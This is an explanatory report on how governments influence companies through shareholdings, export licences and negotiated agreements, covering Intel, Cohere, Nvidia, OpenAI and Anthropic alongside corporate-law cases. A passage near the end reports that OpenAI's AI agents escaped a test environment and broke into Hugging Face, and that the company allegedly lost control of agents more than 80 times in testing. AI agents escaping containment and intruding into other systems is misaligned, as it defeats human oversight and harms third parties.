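The public knows far more about the Intel stake than about the Cohere stake, mostly because Intel is a listed company. American securities rules require listed companies to report major agreements outside their ordinary business within four business days. Intel's filings included the price, the number of shares, the voting promise and the warrant, and made them public faster than a freedom-of-information request could have. Cohere has no listed shares, so it didn't have to report its deal this way. US Steel's shares stopped trading when Nippon Steel bought it, but Delaware makes company charters public, so outsiders can read the terms of the golden share.

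These rules serve investors, and a company has to report only what matters to investors. *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) defined a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when deciding how to vote. A government veto that delayed a company's main product for six months would almost certainly be material. A quiet request to drop one safety test might not be, because it would cost the company nothing. When a company publishes a contract, it may also leave out terms that are not material and that it normally keeps private.

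It is also usually legal for a company to say nothing about its dealings with officials. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue for securities fraud over an omission only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. A company that has never discussed these dealings therefore risks little by staying silent.

The government has fewer disclosure duties than a private shareholder. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a listed American company normally has to report its holding, and one that wants to influence control must also describe its plans. The Securities Exchange Act exempts federal departments from its provisions unless a provision names them, so the government doesn't have to state its intentions, even though they matter more to the public than any other shareholder's.

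### Auditors and members of parliament

CDEV reports to parliament through the finance minister and publishes annual reports, summaries of its corporate plans, and special examinations. Canadian law requires a special examination at least every ten years, in which auditors check whether a Crown corporation manages its assets and operations properly. Auditors can see documents that the public cannot, so they could read the Cohere agreement and report whether CDEV had followed it. They would have less reason to ask whether the agreement should have covered safety.

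An audit can show whether a publicly funded body followed its rules, as in a Canadian case that Conservative MPs compare with Cohere. In 2024 the Auditor General found that Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federally funded body that gave grants to green technology companies, had awarded C$59 million to ten ineligible projects and had not followed its conflict-of-interest policies in 90 cases. The House of Commons then ordered the government to hand over documents. Departments withheld or blacked out some of them, and the dispute blocked most other House business for months, until the prime minister suspended parliament in January 2025. Opposition MPs who want to see the Cohere terms may not have the majority needed to pass a similar order.

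Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has set the clearest rule on what members of parliament can learn. Green members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, had asked the government about matters at Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, including train delays, investment agreements for the network, and the Stuttgart 21 station project. The government refused to answer some questions, arguing in part that Deutsche Bahn is a company under private law that runs its own business.

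In November 2017 the court ruled that the government had violated the members' right to information. It held that the federal government answers to parliament for companies in which it holds a majority, both for what those companies do and for how officials use the shares. It also held that secrecy duties in contracts or company law do not by themselves justify refusing to answer a parliamentary question. Deutsche Bahn could not claim a constitutional right to protect its business secrets, because the state owns all of it and such rights protect people against the state.

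The government can still refuse to respond if an answer would harm the public interest, which can include the commercial interests of its own companies. But it must explain the refusal, and it must first consider answering in confidence through the Bundestag's office for classified documents. A confidential answer keeps the information from competitors, but also from the public.

Under this rule, a German government with a majority stake in an AI developer would have to answer questions about the company's safety tests or give its reasons for refusing. With a stake as small as Canada's in Cohere appears to be, it would have to answer only for its own conduct as a shareholder, which would still include Lewis's questions about how much the government owns and what rights it has. Only members of parliament have the right to these answers, so a security researcher would need to find one willing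 to ask.

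## Can other shareholders hold a state owner to account?

Other shareholders can sue over what a state owner does to their investment, but they seldom win much. Delaware law makes a controlling shareholder answer to the other owners, and this would normally cover a government with 60 per cent of a company but not one with 10 per cent. However, sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent, blocks most claims against the United States. AIG's largest shareholder fought the government for more than six years over the 2008 rescue and recovered nothing, though a jury awarded investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac $612 million in 2023. These cases concerned investors' financial losses, and an investor could bring a similar claim against a safety measure that cuts profits.

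### What a controlling shareholder owes in Delaware

Ordinary shareholders may vote purely in their own interest, but a controlling shareholder has duties to the others because it can use the company to enrich itself at their expense. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock (2010), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, illustrate the danger with a hypothetical businessman, Victor Black, who owns 60 per cent of Company A and 80 per cent of Company B. If Black makes A sign a contract that favours B, every dollar that moves from A to B costs him 60 cents and earns him 80, while A's other owners lose 40 cents.

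Delaware courts normally leave business decisions to the directors. For a contract like Black's, they traditionally required "entire fairness", meaning a fair price and a fair process, and Black had to prove both. If independent directors or the other shareholders had properly approved the contract, the burden of proof moved to whoever challenged it.

A shareholder with most of the votes has control automatically. Below half, judges used to ask whether the shareholder actually ran the company's decisions. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court found that a shareholder with 43.3 per cent had control because the other directors gave way to it. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk, with 21.9 per cent of the votes, controlled Tesla, at least when it set his pay. The state's supreme court later restored the pay package because it thought cancellation was the wrong remedy.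 According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a site on corporate law, such findings were hard to predict, although judges had been moving towards more formal tests since 2006, partly out of concern about weak lawsuits.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature replaced this inquiry with a definition, in a law known as SB 21. A controlling shareholder is now someone who meets one of three tests:

- it has a majority of the votes;
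- it has a right to choose directors who make up a majority of the board;
- it has at least a third of the votes, and enough managerial authority to give it the same power in practice as a majority owner.

SB 21 also made conflicted deals easier to defend. In *Match Group* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court had held that a controlling shareholder could avoid a fairness review only with approval from both an independent committee and the minority shareholders. Now either approval is enough, except when the controlling shareholder is taking the company private, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court*. A controlling shareholder that meets the conditions is protected from damages and from an order undoing the deal, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*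 (2026). SB 21 also ended damages against controlling shareholders for carelessness alone and narrowed the company records that shareholders can inspect.

Rock and Kahan (2026), in *The New Political Economy*, call the recent changes to Delaware's corporate law "unprecedented". Lawyers at Stradley Ronon write that Delaware's SB 21 effectively undid the case law that had protected minority shareholders (*Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections for Controlling Stockholder*). Supporters had argued that companies needed predictable rules and would otherwise incorporate elsewhere. A minority shareholder challenged the law, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026, including its application to earlier deals (WilmerHale, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation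 Law*, 2026).

### A 10 per cent stake and a 60 per cent stake

Under SB 21, a government with 10 per cent of the votes and no right to pick most of the board is not a controlling shareholder, even if its officials often call the chief executive. Before 2025, an investor could have argued that tariffs, export licences and grants gave the government actual control of a company. That argument now fails if the government has less than a third of the votes, because the new definition starts from votes and board rights.

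A golden share doesn't meet the definition either, since it carries one vote or none. This hardly matters for US Steel, because Nippon Steel bought the whole company, so there are no minority shareholders to object to how the president uses his veto.

Suppose a government with a controlling 60 per cent stake in an AI developer made it sell its models to the army at half price. The government would be on both sides of the deal. A court could therefore review whether the price was fair, unless an independent committee or the other shareholders had approved the deal.

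Holding back a dangerous model is different because the government takes nothing from the company. In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, a Delaware judge held that a controlling shareholder may generally vote in its own interest but must not harm the company intentionally or through gross negligence. Controlling shareholders no longer have to pay damages for carelessness, so the duty not to cause deliberate harm matters most. An official who blocks a profitable release to protect the public knows that the company will lose money, so other shareholders could call the harm intentional. The government could reply that it meant to prevent an accident that would also have ruined the company.

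### Why sovereign immunity matters more than the duties

In practice, the United States would rarely have to make that reply. Kahan and Rock repeat their example with the Treasury in place of Black. The Treasury controls both a car lender and a carmaker, much as it controlled GMAC and General Motors in 2009, and presses the lender to offer the carmaker's customers cheap loans. The lender's other shareholders want to sue.

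They can't keep the case in Delaware's courts, because the federal government can move any suit against it to federal court. There they must fit their claim into one of three laws in which Congress has consented to lawsuits:

- **The Federal Tort Claims Act** allows damages for many wrongs by federal officials, but not for discretionary decisions. It is also unclear whether breaking a shareholder's duty of loyalty counts as the kind of wrong the Act covers.
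- **The Tucker Act** covers contracts and some claims for money under the Constitution or federal law. It creates no rights of its own, so the shareholders would need to find one elsewhere.
- **The Administrative Procedure Act** lets a court stop an unlawful decision but not award damages, and the government can argue that Congress left the decision to its discretion.

Kahan and Rock think that no rational lawyer would take the damages claim for a share of the winnings, even if the breach were clear. Their fuller study, *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (2011), concludes that federal law has "largely displaced, but hardly replaced" Delaware's limits on controlling shareholders. They saw little hope in court review, so the remaining options were to invent new forms of accountability or sell the shares quickly. Verret's *Treasury Inc* goes further, arguing that none of the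 six main theories of corporate law works when the controlling shareholder has sovereign immunity.

The lender's shareholders could sue its directors instead, including any the Treasury chose, but most Delaware companies have used a state law to protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness. That protection ends if directors act in bad faith, such as by approving loans they know are bad for the company. The directors could argue that keeping a powerful owner friendly was good for the company, even if it meant making a bad loan. Kahan and Rock found no case that settled whether this is a valid defence.

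They also considered pressure by telephone. In 2009 Barney Frank, a congressman from Massachusetts, called General Motors' chief executive about a distribution centre in his state that the company planned to close, and it stayed open. A chief executive who gives in to such a call may be protecting his own job, which could count as bad faith. But a shareholder who wants to sue him on the company's behalf must normally ask the board to sue first, unless the directors are too compromised to decide.

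The most promising claim in 2010 was a request to block the loans as unfair, which didn't require proof that any director had behaved badly. Since SB 21, approval by an independent committee can defeat that claim as well. Kahan and Rock advised Delaware's courts to avoid a confrontation with Washington and suggested using Rule 19, a court procedure that lets a judge dismiss a case when someone essential to it cannot be made to take part.

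### AIG: an illegal deal and no damages

The AIG litigation largely confirmed their pessimism. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer up to $85 billion and demanded 79.9 per cent of its equity in return. Starr International, AIG's largest shareholder, sued in two courts in 2011. Maurice Greenberg, AIG's former chief executive, ran Starr.

In *Starr v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York*, Starr argued that the bank had become a controlling shareholder of AIG and broken its duties under Delaware law, partly by using AIG's money to pay AIG's trading partners in full. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in January 2014, holding that Delaware's duties could not apply. The bank had rescued AIG to protect the national economy, and a duty to put AIG's shareholders first would have conflicted with that task.

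The ruling put the public interest ahead of the shareholders' by removing a duty, and the court created no public forum to replace it. The ruling also relied on the Federal Reserve's role in emergencies, so a department that bought shares in an AI developer in ordinary times might find it harder to argue that federal law had displaced Delaware's.

In *Starr v. United States*, Starr asked the Court of Federal Claims for up to $40 billion. After a trial in late 2014, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that the Federal Reserve could charge interest on an emergency loan but had no power to take ownership of the borrower. He awarded no damages, however, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless.

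In May 2017 an appeals court threw out Wheeler's finding of illegality too. It held that the complaint about the new shares belonged to AIG, whose board had decided in 2013 not to sue. Nobody could therefore get a final ruling on whether the government had been entitled to the shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a contract claim succeeds

Investors in the two mortgage companies sued over the 2012 deal that sent nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury. They lost most of their claims, largely because the law under which the regulator ran the companies barred such suits, but a contract claim survived. Courts read into every contract a promise of good faith, which stops one side from using its discretion to destroy what the other could reasonably expect to get. The terms of the companies' shares were a contract, and the investors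 argued that they could not have expected to lose every future dividend.

A first jury could not agree in 2022. In August 2023 a second jury awarded the investors $612.4 million, which the defendants contested. By comparison, the two companies paid the Treasury about $130 billion in 2013 alone. The award was against the companies and the regulator that ran them. The Treasury, which had received the profits, was no longer a defendant.

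The result is probably better evidence about contracts than about state ownership. A private investor who buys shares alongside a government could ask for written protections in advance and sue if they were broken, provided a court could enforce them against whoever made them. Someone who owns no shares has no such contract.

### The Intel lawsuit

The Intel case involves many of these problems. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in Delaware on March 5, 2026. His suit is mainly derivative, so he sues on Intel's behalf and any damages would go to the company. The defendants are Intel's 12 directors, including one who joined after the deal, along with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department.

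Paisner had demanded Intel's records in November 2025. Intel first refused, then gave him some board minutes and questionnaires its directors had filled in. The minutes became his best evidence. On August 18, 2025, Dave Shapiro, a Commerce Department official, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro said he could not predict the consequences of a refusal, and that the board should think about the value of having a friend in the administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Shapiro appears to be the official Trump later put on US Steel's board.

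Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, makes four claims:

- The directors broke their duties by approving the deal in fear of the president, without finding out whether it was legal, and by accepting a promise of votes that protects their own seats.
- They wasted Intel's property by giving away shares for money that the government already owed the company.
- The agreement is void because no law lets the government take shares in a listed company.
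- The voting promise weakened Paisner's own vote, a claim that he makes for himself.

Paisner wants the court to cancel the government's shares and its warrant, return the shares in escrow to Intel and award damages. The *Los Angeles Times* valued the government's shares at $27.1 billion on December 1, so a win for him could be very expensive for the Treasury.

The waste claim looks weaker than he suggests. By his own account, Intel had received $2.2 billion of its grant by the end of June 2025 and had earned another $850 million that the government had not yet paid. Much of the rest still depended on milestones, so the government gave something up by paying early. But Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reports that Intel's accounts allocated only $5.81 to each of the first 275 million shares it issued, when the market price was $24.80.

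Intel's lawyers argue that the directors negotiated better terms, got the money sooner and gave Washington an interest in the company's success. The Commerce Department argues that the CHIPS Act lets the commerce secretary decide the terms of such agreements (Kasanmascheff, in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*). The directors could also say they needed the government's goodwill. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' liability, points out that the government is Intel's regulator, grant provider and defence customer as well as its shareholder. The case could therefore test the defence that Kahan and Rock found unsettled.

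Paisner also has to show why he didn't ask Intel's board to sue. He says its members could not judge the matter independently, because they had approved the deal and feared that Trump would attack them as he had attacked the chief executive. SB 21 makes this harder to show, since it strengthens the presumption that a listed company's directors are independent if the board has found that they meet the stock exchange's standards. A Delaware judge first used that presumption to dismiss shareholder claims in June 2026, in a dispute over pay, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption* (2026). A judge may be unsure how to treat fear of a president, which is an unusual kind of conflict.

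Commerce moved the case to federal court on April 10 (Bloomberg Law, *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026), much as Kahan and Rock would have predicted. The defendants asked the court to dismiss it in May. The *Los Angeles Times* column, dated December 2, mentions no ruling, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Opinions* page lists none in the case between August 27 and November 10. As of early December 2026, the court therefore seems not to have decided whether the case can go ahead. Immunity may be less of an obstacle to Paisner's request to cancel the shares than to a claim for damages against the government, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows orders other than damages.

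Paisner has also sued Nvidia's directors over the chipmaker's arrangements with the government, including fees of 15 per cent on some sales to China, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*. The Intel suit challenges the deal that created the stake, including the promise about votes. If its claim of illegality succeeds, that would mean Commerce should never have had the shares. Neither suit challenges anything the government has done with shares after getting them.

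### When the public goal costs investors money

Courts and regulators outside the United States have faced the conflict between public goals and profits more directly. In 2010 India's government sold 10 per cent of Coal India, the state mining company, to investors. The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, bought about 1 per cent of the company. TCI complained that the government made Coal India sell coal far below world prices, helping power stations and their customers at the investors' expense. Coal India raised its prices in early 2012 but partly reversed the increase under government pressure. That April the government issued a formal directive, as the company's articles allow, requiring it to commit to supplying power producers.

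TCI sued in Indian courts and notified India of a dispute under its investment treaties. It appears never to have won a judgment or an award that changed the prices, and it eventually sold its shares. TCI's case in the Indian courts was difficult because anyone who bought shares in 2010 knew that the government would keep 90 per cent and could issue directives. The low prices also served a public purpose that voters could judge at an election. But TCI's complaint put a figure on a subsidy that appeared in no budget, which is useful even to people who think the subsidy was right.

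In Brazil, the investors' side won a ruling in a dispute over Eletrobras, the largest power company. Eletrobras had private shareholders, but the federal government held most of the votes. In September 2012 the government offered power companies early renewal of their concessions if they accepted much lower tariffs, as part of a plan to cut electricity bills by about a fifth. At a meeting that December, the government voted for Eletrobras to renew, over the objections of minority shareholders. Eletrobras reported a loss of about 6.9 billion reais for the year, mainly because the new terms cut the value of its assets.

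Under Brazilian company law, a state owner has the duties of a controlling shareholder but may direct a company towards the public interest that justified creating it. The law also forbids shareholders to vote where their interests conflict with the company's. In May 2015 the securities regulator, the CVM, found that the government had broken this second rule by voting on the renewal of the company's concession contracts when it was also the other party to them, and fined it 500,000 reais. The government could appeal. The fine was tiny compared with the company's loss, the minority shareholders received nothing, and the renewed concessions stayed in place.

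The CVM objected to the government voting on its own contract, and could do so without rejecting cheaper electricity as a goal. A similar rule for an AI developer could stop a government from voting on the developer's contracts with the government's army while still letting it vote for a safety policy. It would be less clear how to treat a government that regulates the developer and also votes on how the developer responds to the regulation.

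### What shareholder suits do for the public

Paisner, Starr, TCI and the Fannie Mae investors all complained of losing money. None had to show that the government's choice harmed anyone outside the company, and a judge in such a case has no reason to ask. If a government owned 60 per cent of an AI developer and let it release a model after a weak safety test, the other shareholders might profit from the release, and would then have no loss to sue over.

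Other shareholders' interests sometimes coincide with the public's. Delaware courts can hold directors liable for making no serious effort to monitor a risk that is central to the business. After contaminated ice cream killed three people in 2015, the state's supreme court let a shareholder of the manufacturer, Blue Bell, sue its directors for having no system to oversee food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit for $237.5 million in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX. The prospect of being sued gives directors a reason to take safety seriously. But these suits came after people had died and the companies had lost money, and they were against directors, so a similar suit would not hold a government liable for pressing for the release.

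Minority shareholders can more easily challenge a safety measure that costs the company money. Suppose a government that owns 60 per cent of a company has its directors delay a model's release for six months, and the minutes record that they did so for the public's sake although it would hurt the company. Minority shareholders could quote those minutes as evidence of bad faith. Sovereign immunity would protect the government from most such suits, but the directors could still be sued, and the government would need their votes for the next delay. Officials take this threat seriously. The British Treasury gave it as one of its reasons for not pressing RBS on climate change.

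The risk is smaller at Delaware public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, and courts will normally accept their decision if it is informed and they have no conflict of interest. Directors can therefore defend a costly delay much more easily. The public gains no new right to sue over a reckless release, however, because Delaware lets only shareholders enforce the duty to balance, and generally only those with at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

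## When do licences and private agreements take the place of rules?

Licences and private agreements take the place of rules when a company needs something only the government can grant and officials ask for a promise in return, which they can do without owning any shares. In 2025 Washington asked Nvidia and AMD for 15 per cent of their chip revenue from China in exchange for export licences. Two state attorneys general let OpenAI restructure after it agreed that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt releases. Such terms can go further than a general rule, but usually only the officials who negotiated them can enforce them. A company that wants the bargain rarely takes it to court. Anthropic did go to court after refusing the Pentagon's contract terms, and by late November 2026 it had won one case and lost another.

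### The rescues of 2008

Regulation by deal means that a government negotiates terms for a particular company's conduct instead of setting a general rule. The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring named the practice in "Regulation by Deal" (2009), an article about the American response to the financial crisis.

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns by financing about $29 billion of Bear Stearns's assets. In September officials found no buyer for Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt, and a day later the Federal Reserve rescued AIG. In October the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and asked them to sign a short document accepting government capital. All nine signed that day, and the Treasury committed $125 billion to them. Congress had approved the money ten days earlier,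 mainly to buy troubled mortgage assets.

Davidoff (2008), in *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis?*, attributed the pattern partly to the investment bankers who led and staffed the government's team. They handled the crisis as a series of deals that pushed the limits of the law. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in a summary of the research, adds that contracts let officials avoid some legal constraints and defend a deal on the grounds that both sides had negotiated it, without relying on clear authority from a statute.

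When the US government handled failing firms case by case in 2008 instead of by rule, the main thing it gave up was consistency. Bear Stearns's creditors got all their money back and Lehman's did not, and investors had no published standard for predicting which firm the government would save next. A rule would have had to set out a test for rescues, and people could have objected to that test.

Scholars disagreed about how much the law constrained the government during the financial crisis. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, the law professor Eric Posner wrote that Davidoff and Zaring saw legal constraints where he and his co-author Adrian Vermeule saw gaps that the executive exploited. The AIG litigation gives Posner some support, since it ended without a final ruling on whether the government could take the shares. But lawyers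 still had to fit every rescue to some statute, and the government said it lacked the legal authority to lend to Lehman.

### What the government has to trade

A government can use almost anything it has the power to refuse as leverage over a company. A licence lets a company sell its product, merger clearance lets it buy a rival, and a contract brings in revenue. Forbearance, which means choosing not to sue or prosecute, removes a threat. The law often gives officials wide discretion over these decisions, so they can set a condition and leave the company to decide whether accepting it is better than being refused. Nippon Steel, for example, accepted the US government's golden share in US Steel because it wanted to buy the company.

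A government can use a deal to impose a condition it could not have ordered directly. No general law lets a president order a steelmaker to keep a plant open, but the golden share lets him block the closure. The biggest difference between a deal and a rule is that an agency needs authority for what a rule demands, but often needs authority only for what it gives up in a deal.

American courts limit such trades in one field, building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beach bungalow with a larger house, and the commission would agree only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court held that a condition must serve the same purpose that would have justified refusing the permit. The commission said the house would block the view of the sea from the road, but a path along the beach would not restore that view. Later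 cases added that the condition must be roughly proportionate to the harm, and in 2013 the Court extended the test to demands for money.

The Court has never applied this test to export licences or to terms for AI developers. The test is still useful for judging a bargain, because it separates conditions that reduce the danger from conditions that merely exploit the company's need for approval.

### Fifteen per cent of chip sales to China

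Nvidia and AMD design the chips that most AI developers use. In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent each of them an "is-informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a particular product. The letters covered AMD's MI308 and Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits on exports to China. The government softened its position in July as part of a trade truce with China. In August the two companies agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their China sales in exchange for licences, and Trump confirmed the deal (Fortune (2025)).

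The government published no regulation setting out the terms. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 per cent or more, but that no regulation required it. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legality and mechanics, and that other companies might get similar deals, according to Tom's Hardware.

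Two objections came up almost immediately. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Kendler, a former official who is now a lawyer at Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out that the Constitution also bans federal taxes on exports, though not user fees. Congress can authorise a charge. Arms manufacturers, for example, pay the State Department an annual fee under a statute, but the fee does not rise with their sales.

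The payment also fits badly with the reason for export controls. Money paid to the Treasury would not reduce any advantage the Chinese army could gain from the H20, and if it could gain none, there was no security reason to require a licence. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Fortune that the deal suggested "political whim" was deciding what companies could sell. Chinese developers who rely on American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones, which is a respectable argument for licensing H20 sales but does not justify the 15 per cent.

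Neither company sued. The likely reason, according to PC Gamer, is that the administration decides who gets licences, so a company could win in court and then receive none.

In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, and raised the government's share to 25 per cent, with similar terms for AMD and Intel. The administration then put the arrangement into effect through two formal legal steps (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A proclamation of January 14, 2026 put a 25 per cent tariff on certain imported chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. A new export rule requires the chips to pass a security review in the United States before they go to China. Chips made in Taiwan therefore enter the United States, incur the tariff, and go on to China. Charging the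 import instead of the export gives the government a better answer to both objections, although an article in Lawfare still calls the arrangement an illegal fee.

The new form, a tariff, is better for outsiders because anyone can read the rate, it applies to every company whose chips fit the description, and importers can challenge it in the Court of International Trade. However, it did not require public comment. Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rule-making and court review, so even a formal export rule gives the public much less opportunity to comment or sue than most rules do. The August deal therefore bypassed less public procedure than a similar deal in another field would have. Its more serious problem was that it sidestepped a limit Congress had set on fees.

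### OpenAI and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's oversight. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could each have challenged the plan in court.

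OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to object. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it. OpenAI got a new public benefit corporation without the old caps on investors' profits. The caps might eventually have sent trillions of dollars to the nonprofit, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an AI newsletter. In return, OpenAI accepted terms that appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, in similar form, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

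- The nonprofit alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
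- The company publishes a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- The California attorney general gets at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or of the company's mission. Senior staff must also be available to meet his office every quarter.

The ban on considering profits goes further than the balancing duty that directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. A shareholder who sued over an expensive delay would have to argue that the directors should have broken the company's charter.

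The California memorandum is a contract. A San Francisco court settles disputes about it, and it ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot withdraw on its own, but a future attorney general could release the company without asking anyone else. The public has no rights under the memorandum. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", so they depend on one state official to act for them.

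The public can read far more about these terms than about Canada's stake in Cohere. But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right to approve safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, points out that outsiders therefore don't know what OpenAI counts as a safety decision.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance. He did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the delays mattered. In October 2025, before this testimony, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

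The arrangement did not prevent OpenAI's worst known safety failure. In July 2026 hundreds of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The power to halt a release was also of little use, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing the models.

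California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had promised in the memorandum to give the Attorney General's office "timely information about its operations". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major lab faces, and that it had been sharing information constructively (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

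The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it, but the general laws Bonta chose let him ask for civil penalties, the company's profits from the alleged conduct, and a court order changing its practices. He could use those laws because the memorandum reserved all his other rights. If the deal had traded those rights away, California would have been in a much weaker position in November.

### Testing by agreement

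No federal law requires developers to submit a model for testing before they release it, so the US government relies on agreements and requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI models. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had published results for a model from each company. The agreements gave the institute no power to stop a release, and a developer that ignored a bad result would have broken no rule, though it would have risked embarrassment if the result came out.

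A June 2026 order kept the sharing of models before release voluntary. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which is closer to control, because officials affected the release date without using a legal power to block it. The delay may well have been right if the model was dangerous, but a request that the company accepts leaves no order for a court to review and does not bind other developers. A company may also find it hard to refuse when it depends on the same government for contracts and export permission.

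The administration had used that second kind of leverage on Anthropic. In June 2026 it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over concerns that users could bypass their security restrictions. A few weeks later the two sides agreed on guardrails and the government lifted the controls, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Unlike the 15 per cent charge on chips, this condition would pass the test in *Nollan*, because the guardrails addressed the danger that justified the controls.

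On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", and NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

| Arrangement | What the company agrees to | Legal force | What the public can see | Who can enforce it |
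|---|---|---|---|---|
| California memorandum with OpenAI | A duty to the mission alone on safety, a committee that can halt releases, and notice of major changes | A contract | The memorandum, but not the contract on the committee's approval right | The state attorney general |
| Delaware's terms for OpenAI | Largely the same | Conditions for not objecting, some of them now in the company's charter | An official summary and the charter | The state attorney general, and for the charter also shareholders |
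| Federal testing agreements of 2024 | Access to major new models | Memoranda with no power to block a release | A summary and some test results | Nobody outside the agreement |
| Order of June 2026 | Sharing models before release | Voluntary | The order | Nobody, if a company declines |
| Delay of GPT-5.6 | Holding back one model | None, because it was a request | The fact of the delay | Nobody |
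| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | The accord | Nobody directly |

The last row includes the word "directly" because a company might still face a legal claim over a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce. In its suit, California argues that OpenAI misled the public with its assurances about safety. If that argument succeeds, a company that advertises its compliance with a voluntary accord and then ignores the accord could face a similar claim.

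### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a company refuses a bargain. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A military doesn't want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it may carry out, and a supplier may decline to sell a product for purposes it considers dangerous.

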